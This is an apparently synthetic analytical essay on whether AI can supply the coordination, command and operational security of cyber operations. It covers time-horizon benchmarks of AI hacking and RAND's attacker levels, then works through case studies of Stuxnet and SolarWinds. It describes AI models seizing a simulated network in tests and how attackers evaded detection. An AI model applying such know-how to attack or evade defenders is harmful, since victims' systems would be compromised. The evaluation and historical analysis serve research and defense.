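# Team coordination, command and operational security in cyber operations, and whether AI can supply them

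## What labor-hour counts measure and what they leave out

A cyber operation is an organized attempt to get into someone else's computer systems to steal information, extort money or do damage. One person can run a small one over a weekend, but criminal gangs, intelligence services and military units run the larger ones as teams. Besides people who can hack, a team needs coordination, command and operational security. Coordination means dividing up the work and fitting the results together. Command means choosing the target and deciding when to go on and when to stop. Operational security means that the whole team keeps defenders from noticing the operation or finding out who is behind it.

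AI models now do a good deal of the hacking themselves. Forecasters often measure how much this helps an attacker in labor-hour equivalents, the hours a skilled person would need to do the same work. They then compare the total with the staff of a gang or a spy agency. The unit is a reasonable choice because skilled labor has been scarce. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2025), link the modest role of cyberattacks in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine to the labor required, because a sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of work. If a model can supply those hours for a few dollars, a small gang would seem to gain the reach of an intelligence service. Whether that inference overstates what AI adds is in dispute, and much of the disagreement is about how people calculate the labor-hour figure.

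### How a test result becomes a number of hours

METR, a research nonprofit, devised the method for software tasks, and others have carried it over to hacking. Testers collect tasks and establish how long each one takes a human expert. Then they run an AI model on the tasks and plot its success rate against the expert's time. Success usually falls as the tasks get longer. The point at which the fitted curve drops to a chosen success rate, mostly 50 or 80 percent, is the model's time horizon. In the usual version, the chance of success on a task is

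P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the expert's time, h is the 50 percent horizon and b is the steepness of the fall. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b is 1, the 80 percent horizon is only a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, so a 50 percent figure from one group and an 80 percent figure from another are not comparable as they stand.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. In one example from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per task. In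 February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of task that models could complete at this success rate had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

AISI can no longer calculate a horizon without the token limit, because the best models solve nearly all of its longest tasks. Only six tasks in its set take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time. A little earlier, in April 2026, the AI safety firm Lyptus Research had produced firmer figures for somewhat weaker models. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50 percent horizons of roughly three hours on a budget of two million tokens. A larger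 budget raised the figure to about 10.5 hours. By comparison, *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) gives a 50 percent horizon of six minutes for the best models of mid-2025, though that test allowed each model only one attempt per task and so probably underestimated them.

The newest result is reported in hours of machine time, not labor-hours. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) covers a December 2026 test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with serious defenses and no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every completed run, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168. The older GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours for the same job, so a forecaster who mistook running time for work done would credit the weaker model with nearly three times as much work. Converting the result to labor-hours would require knowing how long human experts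 take on the same network, which the article doesn't report.

Even where human times exist, they are less reliable than they look. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, based many estimates on hacking competitions, where the recorded time is that of the fastest entrant, usually a team, and so is a poor guide to how long one typical expert needs. An hour of human time also does not represent a fixed amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 software tasks and found that between two and 30 minutes, tasks that took humans longer were hardly any harder for an AI. Progressing from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. As *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of coding agents,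 warns, a horizon of one working day does not mean that an agent can work alone for a day.

Forecasters convert labor hours into money or multiply them by the number of model copies. *Open AI GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos on Cyber Hacking* reports that in AISI's testing, a reverse-engineering puzzle (working out what a program does without its source code) took a human expert about 12 hours. GPT-5.5 solved it in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, for $1.73. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, the model did $600 worth of work. By the same method, a thousand copies would do 12,000 hours of work, or six working years, for $1,730.

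But solving one puzzle a thousand times is worth no more than solving it once. The multiplication is meaningful only if there are a thousand different tasks worth doing and someone or something to assign them.

Long tasks also cost more per labor-hour than short ones. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* describes an AISI study of 289 software and cyber tasks in which token use rose with human task time as a power law, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. These round numbers imply an exponent of about 1.7 or more. At 1.7, one hundred-hour task uses about 25 times as many tokens as a hundred one-hour tasks. The very low price per labor-hour therefore applies to short, well-defined tasks. To get that price for a long operation, someone must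 first divide it into short tasks, which is skilled work that the price does not include.

### RAND's five levels, in person-hours

For the human side of the comparison, forecasters can use a scale of five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, from RAND, an American research organization. RAND (2024) introduced the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study meant to help AI companies work out how much protection their models need. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses OC3 and OC4 as types of attacker in a risk model.

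Each RAND level covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" what a given team could do in a given time. The team is a benchmark, and a real operation at that level may have quite different staffing. The table adds person-hours, which RAND does not give. The conversion assumes a day of 8 hours, a week of 40, a month of 167 and a year of 2,000, the same values as in *The Customer Is the Builder*. It counts RAND's "several" as three to five and "years" as two to five.

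| Level | People and time | Budget, up to | Already in place | Person-hours | Budget per person-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise, several days | $1,000 | Nothing | 24–40 | $25–42 |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure | 120–200 | $50–83 |
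| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure (insiders have access instead) | 5,000–8,350 | $120–200 |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, one year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications | 200,000 | $50 |
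| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, years | $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access developed over decades; state resources | 4–10 million | $100–250 |

The figure in the last column is oddly low for OC4, which describes the ordinary work of leading state-sponsored hacking groups and foreign intelligence agencies. Its $10 million budget comes to $100,000 per person for the year, or $50 an hour, while a criminal syndicate at OC3 has two to four times as much per hour. If the state had to pay its people out of the $10 million, little or nothing would be left for "vast infrastructure", and no budget of this size could buy legal cover or the power to tap a country's telephone lines.

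The infrastructure and the state access must therefore lie outside the budget. RAND's remarks on cost also suggest this. RAND notes that for a state that has already invested, one more attack costs far less than building the ability to attack. Under the definition of OC4, the top nations can run such operations more than 100 times a year, so they can spread the investment over all of them. The sums are large. RAND cites a US Defense Department allocation for 2020 of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations, and a further $2.6 billion for training.

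A forecaster who converts labor hours directly into AI costs leaves out much of what an operation requires. GPT-5.5 solved a puzzle representing 12 hours' worth of work for $1.73. At that rate, the 200,000 hours of labor in OC4, an operation by a leading intelligence agency, would cost about $29,000. That figure covers some 16,700 solved puzzles, but not the servers, standing access to networks or protection from prosecution that RAND included in the same definition. It also treats all 200,000 hours as hacking, whereas RAND's hundred people include specialists in recruiting human sources and in physical operations.

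RAND's OC3 level includes both the ten-person syndicate and insiders, such as a senior member of a company's research team who decides to steal from it. The insider has far fewer resources than the syndicate but already has access, and so needs far fewer than 5,000 hours. RAND groups the two because defending against them takes a comparable investment. That makes sense for defenders, but it means the level can't be read as a quantity of labor.

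RAND writes that attackers vary in funding, expertise, workforce size, existing access and infrastructure, and that it deliberately simplifies these into a single scale. It tells readers to look for the level that fits best and to adjust where their own threat differs. The labor conversion simplifies further by keeping only workforce and time. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) instead scores infrastructure, finance and time separately. Its treatment of time also shows something that person-hours leave out, which is that a patient attacker can wait for favorable conditions and can recover and learn from failed attempts. Enough copies of a model could do 200,000 hours of work in a day, but adding copies would not shorten a year-long wait.

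Infrastructure is the product of earlier labor, so cheap AI labor must make it cheaper to some extent. But the conversion should then count the hours spent building that infrastructure, and OC4's total of 200,000 hours does not include them. Other items on RAND's list, especially legal cover, do not come from labor.

### Coordination, command and operational security

Suppose two friendly intelligence services have each broken into the same foreign network. One plans to read its email for years, and the other plans to wipe its servers soon. The wipe would ruin the first service's operation, however skilled both teams are. Preventing this requires **coordination**, which means dividing an operation into tasks, assigning them, and fitting the results together in the right order. Military forces employ specialists for this. Smeets (2022), in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*,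 describes "targeteers", whose duties include keeping planned operations from interfering with each other.

Coordination also matters within a single operation, because a model that can do several short tasks cannot necessarily complete an operation that takes as many hours as all of them combined. If an operation consists of ten tasks in a row, and a model has an 80 percent chance of completing each, it will complete all ten at the first attempt only about 11 percent of the time, assuming the chances are independent. The rest of the time, someone has to notice which task failed and rearrange what comes after it. AISI tests models on longer chains of tasks. One of its cyber ranges, or simulated networks, involves a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. However, The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months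 ago* points out that a failed run on such a range does not show whether the model lacked hacking skill or could not sustain its planning over a long attack.

**Command** means choosing targets, authorizing risky steps, and deciding when to continue, change course or stop. In 2016 US Cyber Command, the American military's hacking force, prepared Operation Glowing Symphony to disrupt the Islamic State's use of the internet. Smeets recounts that legal experts helped specify the notification plan, the mission checklist and the authorization process. The operation could not have gone ahead without this work, although none of it involved breaking into a system. In an AI test, the testers make the command decisions before the model starts. On Zero Energy the models received one objective, control of the research department's systems, and nobody had to decide whether it was worth the risk of getting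 caught.

**Operational security** is keeping an operation, its tools and the people behind it from being detected or identified. Attackers typically use their own servers to control the machines they have broken into. If investigators get hold of one of those servers, they may be able to watch everything the attackers do with it, however good the break-in was. Labor-hours from a test measure almost none of this ability, because most tests don't penalize carelessness. AISI acknowledged in July 2026 that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Newer scoring systems try to close this gap. Zero Energy did run automated protection software, but it had no human or AI team to respond. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

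There is some evidence that a lack of these capacities has held back even well-staffed attackers. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that cyber weapons have rarely had strategic effects because attackers have struggled to assemble enough experts, to predict with confidence what their operations would do, and to get past complicated secrecy rules. More labor-hours relieve the shortage of experts and may help with prediction, but it is hard to see how they would help with secrecy rules, which restrict who may tell what to whom.

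### Smeets's five elements

Max Smeets, a researcher at ETH Zurich, makes the fullest argument that hacking skill alone does not make a cyber force. In *No Shortcuts*, he argues that the barriers to entry are too high for many states, and sorts what they need into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organizational structure. More than 40 states have publicly set up some kind of military cyber command, but Jake Sepich, who reviewed the book for American University's *Book Review*, takes from it that only seven states have carried out operations meant to disrupt or destroy something.

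Smeets ranks people first, and he includes far more than hackers. A cyber force also needs developers, testers, system administrators, linguists, lawyers, strategists and analysts who know the target's country and habits, so he can infer little from a headcount. In *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, he contrasts cyber forces with air forces. The number of fighter jets of a given type gives a rough idea of an air force's strength, while "500 hackers" could mean almost anything. Exploits, the pieces of code that take advantage of a software flaw, get most of the public attention, although he ranks them last because most operations use flaws that are already known.

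Tools are the software that operators use once they have a way in, and the hard part is testing them beforehand on something that resembles the target. Smeets divides infrastructure into two kinds. Control infrastructure runs a particular operation, and attackers generally discard it if the operation fails. They keep preparatory infrastructure, such as databases of possible targets and practice ranges. He considers a practice range one of the better outward signs of a serious force. Several European states have spent a few million on theirs, and he says the US Army is investing a billion.

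Organization determines whether the other four elements are ever used together. The Netherlands has a well-regarded intelligence service and a separate military cyber command, but according to Smeets that command has never deployed on its own. A unit that may act only in wartime gets little practice and has trouble keeping good people. Closer ties with the intelligence services help, but Sepich points out in his review that blurring the line between espionage and military attack raises the risk of exposure.

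AI labor can now clearly supply some of this. The models that took over Zero Energy built or repaired their own tools and worked out new techniques as they went, so exploits and tools look like much less of a barrier than they did when Smeets published the book in 2022. Models also do well at some of the work on his long list of supporting roles, such as translation. But these examples don't show that AI can supply mandates, legal authority or years of practice against live targets.

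Smeets's argument applies less well to criminal gangs, because he writes about armed forces, most of which answer to parliaments and lawyers, and gangs can do without both. He also does not claim that every operation is hard. He compares the attacker to a thief who wants a handbag from a car. The thief needs only a hammer to smash the window of any parked car on a dark street, but needs far more preparation to take a handbag from one particular car at two in the afternoon while it is moving. An attacker who will accept any victim at any time needs little beyond skill and hours, so a labor-hour count is a reasonable measure of what AI adds for that attacker. The count becomes a worse measure as the attacker grows more particular about the target, the timing and the effect, and OC4 and OC5 consist largely of attackers who are particular about all three.

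## Stuxnet: division of labor and command in a state sabotage operation

Stuxnet was a malicious program designed to wear out one type of machine at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, slowly enough that the engineers there would blame their own equipment. An early version existed by 2007, and researchers discovered a later one in 2010. Journalists and scholars attribute it to the United States and Israel, and the operation's reported code name was Olympic Games.

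Researchers have Stuxnet's code, so what the program did is fairly clear. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs both versions of the attack from the code and pictures of the plant shown on Iranian television. Who did which part of the work is much less certain. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) warns that the sources on the operation are opaque and selective. Much of the story comes from the journalists David Sanger and Kim Zetter, and Sanger relied on interviews with American officials who took part.

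### Who supplied each part

According to Aanonsen, President George W. Bush saw two bad options for stopping Iran's enrichment program. He could support an Israeli air strike, or continue with diplomacy that might fail and would not reassure Israel. He asked his staff for a third option, and US Strategic Command proposed a cyber operation. The CIA had overall responsibility. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and its Israeli counterpart, Unit 8200, also took part. Aanonsen lists US Cyber Command as well, but the United States formed it only after the operation had begun, so it can only have joined partway through.

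The attackers also needed detailed knowledge of the plant. Langner found that the code manipulated individual pressure sensors and their controllers, which required more than general knowledge of enrichment. Iran itself may have revealed some of this information, since Langner worked out the arrangement of the centrifuges from control-room screens shown on television. A spy probably supplied the rest. *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* (Zetter and Modderkolk, 2019) reports that the CIA and Israel's Mossad asked the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, for help in 2004. The AIVD had recruited an Iranian engineer, who got into Natanz by posing as a mechanic for a front company. *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (NL Times, 2019) reports that four intelligence sources confirmed the Dutch contribution to the newspaper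 de Volkskrant.

Next, someone had to work out how to turn access into damage. Iran's centrifuges were obsolete and fragile, so Iran kept the plant running with a protection system that shut off failing centrifuges and released excess gas pressure while the others went on spinning. The first version of Stuxnet took over this system and let the pressure rise while showing operators a loop of normal readings recorded earlier. Designing this attack took experts in centrifuges and experts in industrial controllers, the small computers that run the valves. Langner suspects that they came from the groups that had already been sabotaging Iran's program with faulty equipment, and he points to the CIA and the US Department of Energy. That is a reasonable guess given the two agencies' duties, but it can't be confirmed from the code.

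The evidence about the programmers is also indirect. Langner thinks a small circle of control-system specialists wrote the first version. The later version exploited several previously unknown Windows flaws and used stolen digital certificates to pass as legitimate software. He concludes that a much larger organization had joined, centered in Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters.

Langner argues that the attackers must also have tested Stuxnet on a working replica of part of the plant, filled with real uranium gas, because empty centrifuges respond quite differently. He infers this from the complexity of the attack, since a small mistake could have made it fail, or crashed a controller and alerted the Iranians. A January 2011 New York Times article, cited by the political scientist Jon Lindsay in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), gives this some support by describing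 tests in Israel as crucial.

Finally, the program had to cross into a network isolated from the internet. The first version couldn't spread by itself, so someone had to install it or get an engineer to open an infected file. In the 2019 account, the Iranian engineer carried it in on a USB stick around September 2007. That date fits, since someone uploaded a copy of the first version to a public malware-scanning site the same year.

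In January 2024, however, de Volkskrant published a different story. After interviewing dozens of people, including 19 employees of the Dutch intelligence services, its reporters named a Dutchman, Erik van Sabben, as the infiltrator. According to NL Times's summary, the paper claimed that he installed infected equipment. Langner objected, in comments to SecurityWeek, that a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet. Both stories have the Dutch providing access, but they differ on who went in and how. Both also come largely from one journalist, Huib Modderkolk, so they don't independently confirm each other. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation* describes a debate over how much the Dutch services knew of the operation and whether they properly informed ministers and parliament.

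### Coding labor and the cost of the operation

The best-known estimate of the programming work comes from the security company Symantec, whose *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010) puts the core team at five to ten people working for six months. The security writer Bruce Schneier mentions estimates of eight to ten people for six months. These estimates range from 30 to 60 person-months, or about 5,000 to 10,000 hours.

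A forecaster who counted only the coding would place Stuxnet around RAND's OC3, the level of a ten-person criminal syndicate. But Symantec said that its estimate left out quality assurance, management, the people who set up test systems to mirror the target, and the upkeep of the server that controlled the program. The estimate also could not have included all the work on the first version, which researchers had not yet identified. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, later covered that version for Symantec.

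There are two public figures for the cost of the whole operation, and neither is very good. In *A Cyber Disagreement*, an exchange of letters with Lucas Kello of Oxford, Lindsay cites a report that the Bush administration authorized $300 million for joint covert projects against Iran's nuclear program. SecurityWeek relays a much higher figure from de Volkskrant. Michael Hayden, a former head of both the NSA and the CIA, reportedly told one of the newspaper's sources that Stuxnet cost $1 billion to $2 billion to develop. That figure is second-hand, and the malware experts Costin Raiu and Mikko Hypponen doubted it. Graham Cluley also doubted it in *Stuxnet* and asked how anyone had calculated it.

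The table converts these sums into person-months at an assumed $250,000 per person per year. That rate is deliberately high because a lower one would make coding look like an even smaller part of the whole.

| Assumed cost of the operation | Equivalent person-months | Coding (30–60 person-months) as a share |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million, a tenth of the reported authorization | 1,440 | 2–4% |
| $300 million, the full authorization | 14,400 | 0.2–0.4% |
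| $1 billion, Hayden's reported lower figure | 48,000 | 0.06–0.13% |
| $2 billion, Hayden's reported upper figure | 96,000 | 0.03–0.06% |

The $300 million may be too high for Stuxnet alone because it covered several projects, so the table includes a tenth of it. It may also be too low because, as Lindsay points out, it excludes the infrastructure and experience that the NSA, the CIA and Mossad had already paid for. The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure, since coding would make up half the cost only if the whole operation had cost at most $2.5 million, less than 1 percent of the authorization. At the higher estimates, Stuxnet belongs near RAND's OC5, the top-priority work of the most capable states.

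Some of this money went to things other than labor, such as the centrifuges and uranium that a replica plant needs. But Rebecca Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, concludes that skilled labor, including that of the nuclear engineers, accounted for most of the cost. If she is right, labor-hours are a reasonable unit for measuring an operation like this one, as long as the count isn't limited to people who write code.

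Developers also put some of the coding hours into secrecy. Langner estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack, and most of that into the first version (quoted in Schneier 2013, *More on Stuxnet*). When operational security takes the form of software, it can therefore be counted in labor-hours, and an AI model that writes good code could supply some of it. Someone still has to decide how much secrecy the operation needs and what damage to forgo to keep it.

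### Restraint, a change of plan and discovery

The attackers did much less damage than they could have. If the pressure attack had kept running, it could have turned the gas solid and destroyed hundreds of centrifuges for each infected controller. The program monitored the centrifuges closely and stopped the attack early. Langner believes the purpose was to strain the rotors so that they would break prematurely, though not necessarily during the attack.

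Langner gives a good strategic reason for the attackers' restraint. Iran could make centrifuges faster than they broke. In the summer of 2010 it was running about 4,000 and had another 5,000 in stock, so wrecking all the working machines at once would have bought limited time and revealed the attack. Pakistan lost 4,000 centrifuges to an earthquake in 1981 and still built a bomb. Langner judged that slow, unexplained failures could do as much harm and also make the engineers doubt their own competence. Lindsay puts more weight on fear of discovery, arguing in his letter that the attackers had to keep their aims small because the attack could achieve nothing without secrecy. The two explanations are compatible. Choosing to do less damage required knowledge of Iran's stocks and intentions, which hacking skill alone would not have provided.

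In 2009 the attackers switched to a new version that left the gas pressure alone and changed the speed of the rotors. About once a month it either ran them a third too fast for 15 minutes or slowed them almost to a stop and brought them back up to speed. This attack was much simpler than the pressure attack and much easier to notice. Langner thinks staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard it if they had taken off their ear protection. He found that only the pressure attack showed operators recorded readings, although many retellings, including Aanonsen's, place the recording in the speed attack.

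The new version could also spread by itself through local networks and on USB sticks. According to NL Times, the attackers released updated versions at five Iranian companies that supplied industrial systems to nuclear facilities. The companies' engineers could then unknowingly carry the program into the plant.

It is unclear why the attackers accepted more risk. Iran had been changing the layout of its centrifuges, which would have made the pressure attack useless. The attackers may also have lost their courier, which would explain why the program now had to spread. Neither reason explains why they left the whole pressure attack, switched off, in the new version. That was careless, and it later gave researchers their best evidence of what Stuxnet was for. Langner suspects that new people had taken over and cared less about being discovered, perhaps because they were more interested in testing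 a new kind of weapon than in Natanz.

Others blame particular governments. A 2012 article by Sanger, which Lindsay cites, reported that an order from President Obama had sped up the attacks. The Times of Israel's *Mutually assured cyber destruction?* reports an accusation in the documentary *Zero Days* that Israel exposed Stuxnet by using it too aggressively. We can tell from the code that somebody accepted a greater risk, but not who gave the order or whether the partners agreed.

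The first version went unrecognized for six years, even though antivirus companies could have examined the uploaded copy. The second went unrecognized for about a year, until VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian antivirus firm, found it in 2010. Its rare exploits made it obvious that it was not ordinary malware. By then it had infected roughly 100,000 computers worldwide. In Langner's reconstruction, contractors carried it from Natanz to their other clients, whose own contractors carried it further. The infected machines also sent reports back to the attackers, so he thinks the attackers expected this spread and were watching it. He rejects the popular story that a programming error let it escape from Natanz when an engineer connected a laptop to an infected controller. Langner says this is technically impossible, because the controllers held only the part that did the damage and not the part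 that spread.

The attackers couldn't call off the operation. Nothing in the program could remove the malicious code from an infected controller, and in August 2010 Iran cut the connection to the servers they had used to monitor and update the campaign. Schneier notes that the attackers had already programmed the worm to stop spreading and delete itself on June 24, 2012. Planners can do little to command an operation inside an isolated network once it has begun, so they have to anticipate the decisions and write them into the program.

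### Strong states or skilled organizations

In his 2013 article, Lindsay takes Stuxnet as evidence that the internet favors the strong. He was arguing against the view that it favors the weak because hacking is cheap, attack is becoming easier than defense, and anonymity protects the attacker. Turning a break-in into a weapon, he argues, was so complicated that only strong states could manage it, and it added only marginally to the power they already had over a weaker one. Iran's defenses did not create this difficulty, since the Iranians, as Lindsay says in his letter, relied on default passwords and failed to fix publicly known flaws.

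Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) gives a different explanation. She argues that whether attack or defense has the advantage can be judged only in relation to particular organizational skills and technologies. An operation costs more when its goals are more complex, and less when the organization is better at managing complexity. She considers intelligence the main expense of Stuxnet. Engineers pass on much of the knowledge needed to run a plant without writing it down, so hackers can't steal it from a computer and spies have to collect it on the ground.

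Both arguments depend partly on how much damage Stuxnet did, and the estimates differ widely. In her brief, Slayton estimates that it delayed Iran's program by less than three months. Langner estimates two years, and NL Times refers to estimates of several years. If the operation cost $300 million, each month of delay cost $12.5 million by Langner's estimate and more than $100 million by Slayton's.

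The physical losses fit the shorter delay better. Aanonsen gives an estimate of over a thousand destroyed centrifuges, and Iran had enough in stock in 2010 to replace that many five times over. Langner's two years could still be right if that includes time lost to confusion and cautious operation, which is harder to measure. He also warns that nobody knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the problems in international inspectors' reports from 2009 could have had other causes.

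A delay of three months supports Lindsay's view that cyberattacks add only a little to a strong state's power. A two-year delay achieved without an air strike would be more than marginal, and would also undercut Slayton's judgment that the operation was relatively ineffective. The attackers needed spies, nuclear engineers and a replica plant whichever figure is right. Slayton adds that both sides valued Iran's nuclear program far above what they spent, so a high price might not have deterred the attackers.

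The history of the operation fits Slayton's explanation somewhat better than Lindsay's. Secrecy got worse after a larger organization with more exploits joined, though its arrival should have improved the operation if strength were what mattered most. If the Dutch accounts are right, a small country also provided the most important way into the plant, because its intelligence service had the right person. Neither point shows that a small country could have carried out the rest of the operation.

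One operation can't settle the question, though. In *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, Brandon Valeriano (2017) argues that Stuxnet is probably an outlier and that Slayton does not justify choosing it. He agrees with her that talent and skill are important, and he thinks researchers should study them more.

Langner gives a more practical reason not to be reassured by Stuxnet's cost. Stuxnet needed a state's resources because its makers attacked a unique, secret plant and wanted nobody to notice. Power stations and chemical plants use standard equipment from a handful of suppliers, so an engineer who knows one knows much about the others. An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed can skip the disguise, and one who attacks many plants at once can still succeed if some of the attacks fail. In 2013, Langner expected that developers would eventually package such exploits into ready-made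 software, so that the people assembling an attack would need far less skill.

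## SolarWinds: avoiding detection in a long espionage operation

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software IT departments use to monitor and manage their networks. In 2020 hackers hid a backdoor, a concealed way into a computer, in Orion's routine updates, and about 18,000 organizations downloaded it. The hackers used it to get deeper into fewer than 100 of them and stole email and documents until the security company FireEye exposed the operation that December. The United States and others have officially linked the attack to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to SecurityWeek's *SolarWinds Shares More Information on Cyberattack Impact, Initial Access Vector*. Russia denies involvement, according to CBS News' *SolarWinds*. Investigators have since linked an AI-assisted operation, GTG-20006, to the SVR as well.

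The SolarWinds attackers gave up time and access to stay hidden, while the attackers behind Stuxnet accepted more risk of discovery as they went on. Spies usually lose their source of information when they are caught, but saboteurs may already have done the damage by then.

### The slow route to a compromised update

SolarWinds first dated the break-in to September 2019, but its chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, later gave an earlier date. McNeil (2021), in *SolarWinds CEO*, cites a Dark Reading report that the attackers were probing the company's network by January 2019.

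The attackers tampered with Orion's build process, the automated steps that turn source code into a finished product. Their first known test was on September 12, 2019, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In October, SolarWinds unknowingly sent customers an update containing harmless trial changes. The attackers were testing whether they could insert code without setting off alarms or alerting Orion's developers, according to Krebs on Security (2021). CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes safeguards the attackers added to keep their changes from breaking the build, since a failed build might have led the developers to investigate.

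The attackers inserted the real backdoor, known as Sunburst, on February 20, 2020, 161 days after the first known test. Kevin Mandia, then FireEye's chief executive, testified at the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2021) that the attackers used the months after the October trial to design a backdoor whose network traffic looked like Orion's own. More programmers might have finished the backdoor sooner, but the attackers would still have had to wait for SolarWinds to publish an update.

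Customers began receiving the backdoor in late March. On each machine it did nothing for the first 12 to 14 days, according to FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020). Mandia said that anyone who then noticed strange traffic would be unlikely to connect it with an update installed so much earlier. Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second stage activation* (2021) estimates that the attackers spent about another month choosing victims and preparing separate tools and servers for them. The attackers probably began working inside victims' networks by hand in May.

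The SVR first probed SolarWinds about 16 months before it began spying through Orion, and that spying lasted about seven months. It could wait partly because it had other ways into its victims' networks. At the hearing, senators cited a Wall Street Journal report that the hackers had reached up to 30 percent of the campaign's victims without using SolarWinds. DomainTools cites findings by the security firm Volexity that the same group had stayed in some networks undetected for several years.

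### Giving up most of the victims

In May 2021, SolarWinds estimated that the attackers had used Sunburst to hack fewer than 100 of the 18,000 customers that downloaded it, or under 0.6 percent. The attackers could not have reached all 18,000, because many either never installed the update or ran it on isolated networks, according to The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*. The Internal Revenue Service, for example, had installed Orion on a server with no internet connection, so the backdoor could not contact the attackers.

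Even so, the attackers gave up much of the access they could have had. Most of the infected machines that Microsoft examined had made initial contact and then shown no significant activity. The attackers could also permanently disable the backdoor on any machine they chose. In June 2020 they removed it from SolarWinds's build system, giving up every customer who would otherwise have received it later.

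Microsoft suggests that the attackers may have made the June removal because they already had enough interesting targets. They may also have become nervous. In late May the US Justice Department had noticed unusual traffic from a server running a trial version of Orion, according to a Wired report quoted in Schneier on Security's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (2023). The timing fits, but whether the attackers knew about this is speculation.

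A shortage of staff probably explains part of why the SVR spied on only some of its victims, since someone has to read what the operators steal. If staffing had been the main limit, cheap AI labor would have greatly extended the SVR's reach. But a shortage doesn't explain the June removal. A dormant backdoor needs hardly any labor, so an attacker short of people would do better to leave it in place and return later. Removing it makes more sense as a way to reduce the risk of discovery.

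### Keeping one discovery from revealing the rest

Inside a chosen network, the attackers used Sunburst, the backdoor in Orion, only to install a second tool, which they then used for most of their work. They took care to hide that the second tool had come through Orion. Microsoft infers that they considered the backdoor too valuable to lose. If a victim found the second tool, the attackers would still have the backdoor and their access to other victims.

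Investigators often find further victims by searching for a file name or server address from an earlier case. The attackers made this harder by giving each installed copy of the second tool its own file name, location and settings, and most copies their own server. Microsoft called this an incredible effort that other attackers don't normally make.

Software probably did some of that work. Microsoft thinks the attackers generated the tools from templates, and it found repeated elements, including a recurring prefix in function names. An AI model could presumably produce such variations with little human labor, and perhaps with fewer recognizable patterns. This part of operational security can be measured in labor-hours, but a defender who counts the unique tools and assumes people made each one by hand will overestimate the hours.

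Other precautions slowed the attackers down. Mandia compared a victim's network to a hotel in which most intruders steal the master key. This group wanted room 404, so it got a key that opened only that room, and then got another for room 407. He thought that wrecking the networks would have been easier. FireEye reports that once the attackers could log in as ordinary employees, they removed their tools and even their backdoors. That left little for investigators to find, but it meant a changed password could lock the attackers out.

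FireEye, itself a victim, described this as some of the best operational security it had seen, but hacked companies have an interest in praising their hackers. At the hearing, Senator Ron Wyden objected to the impression that nobody could have stopped the group, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, partly agreed. Smith listed five well-known precautions, such as limiting what each account can do, and said an organization that took all five would in all likelihood have suffered almost no damage. The AI security company Irregular has since scored the group's methods.

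### The estimate of 1,000 engineers

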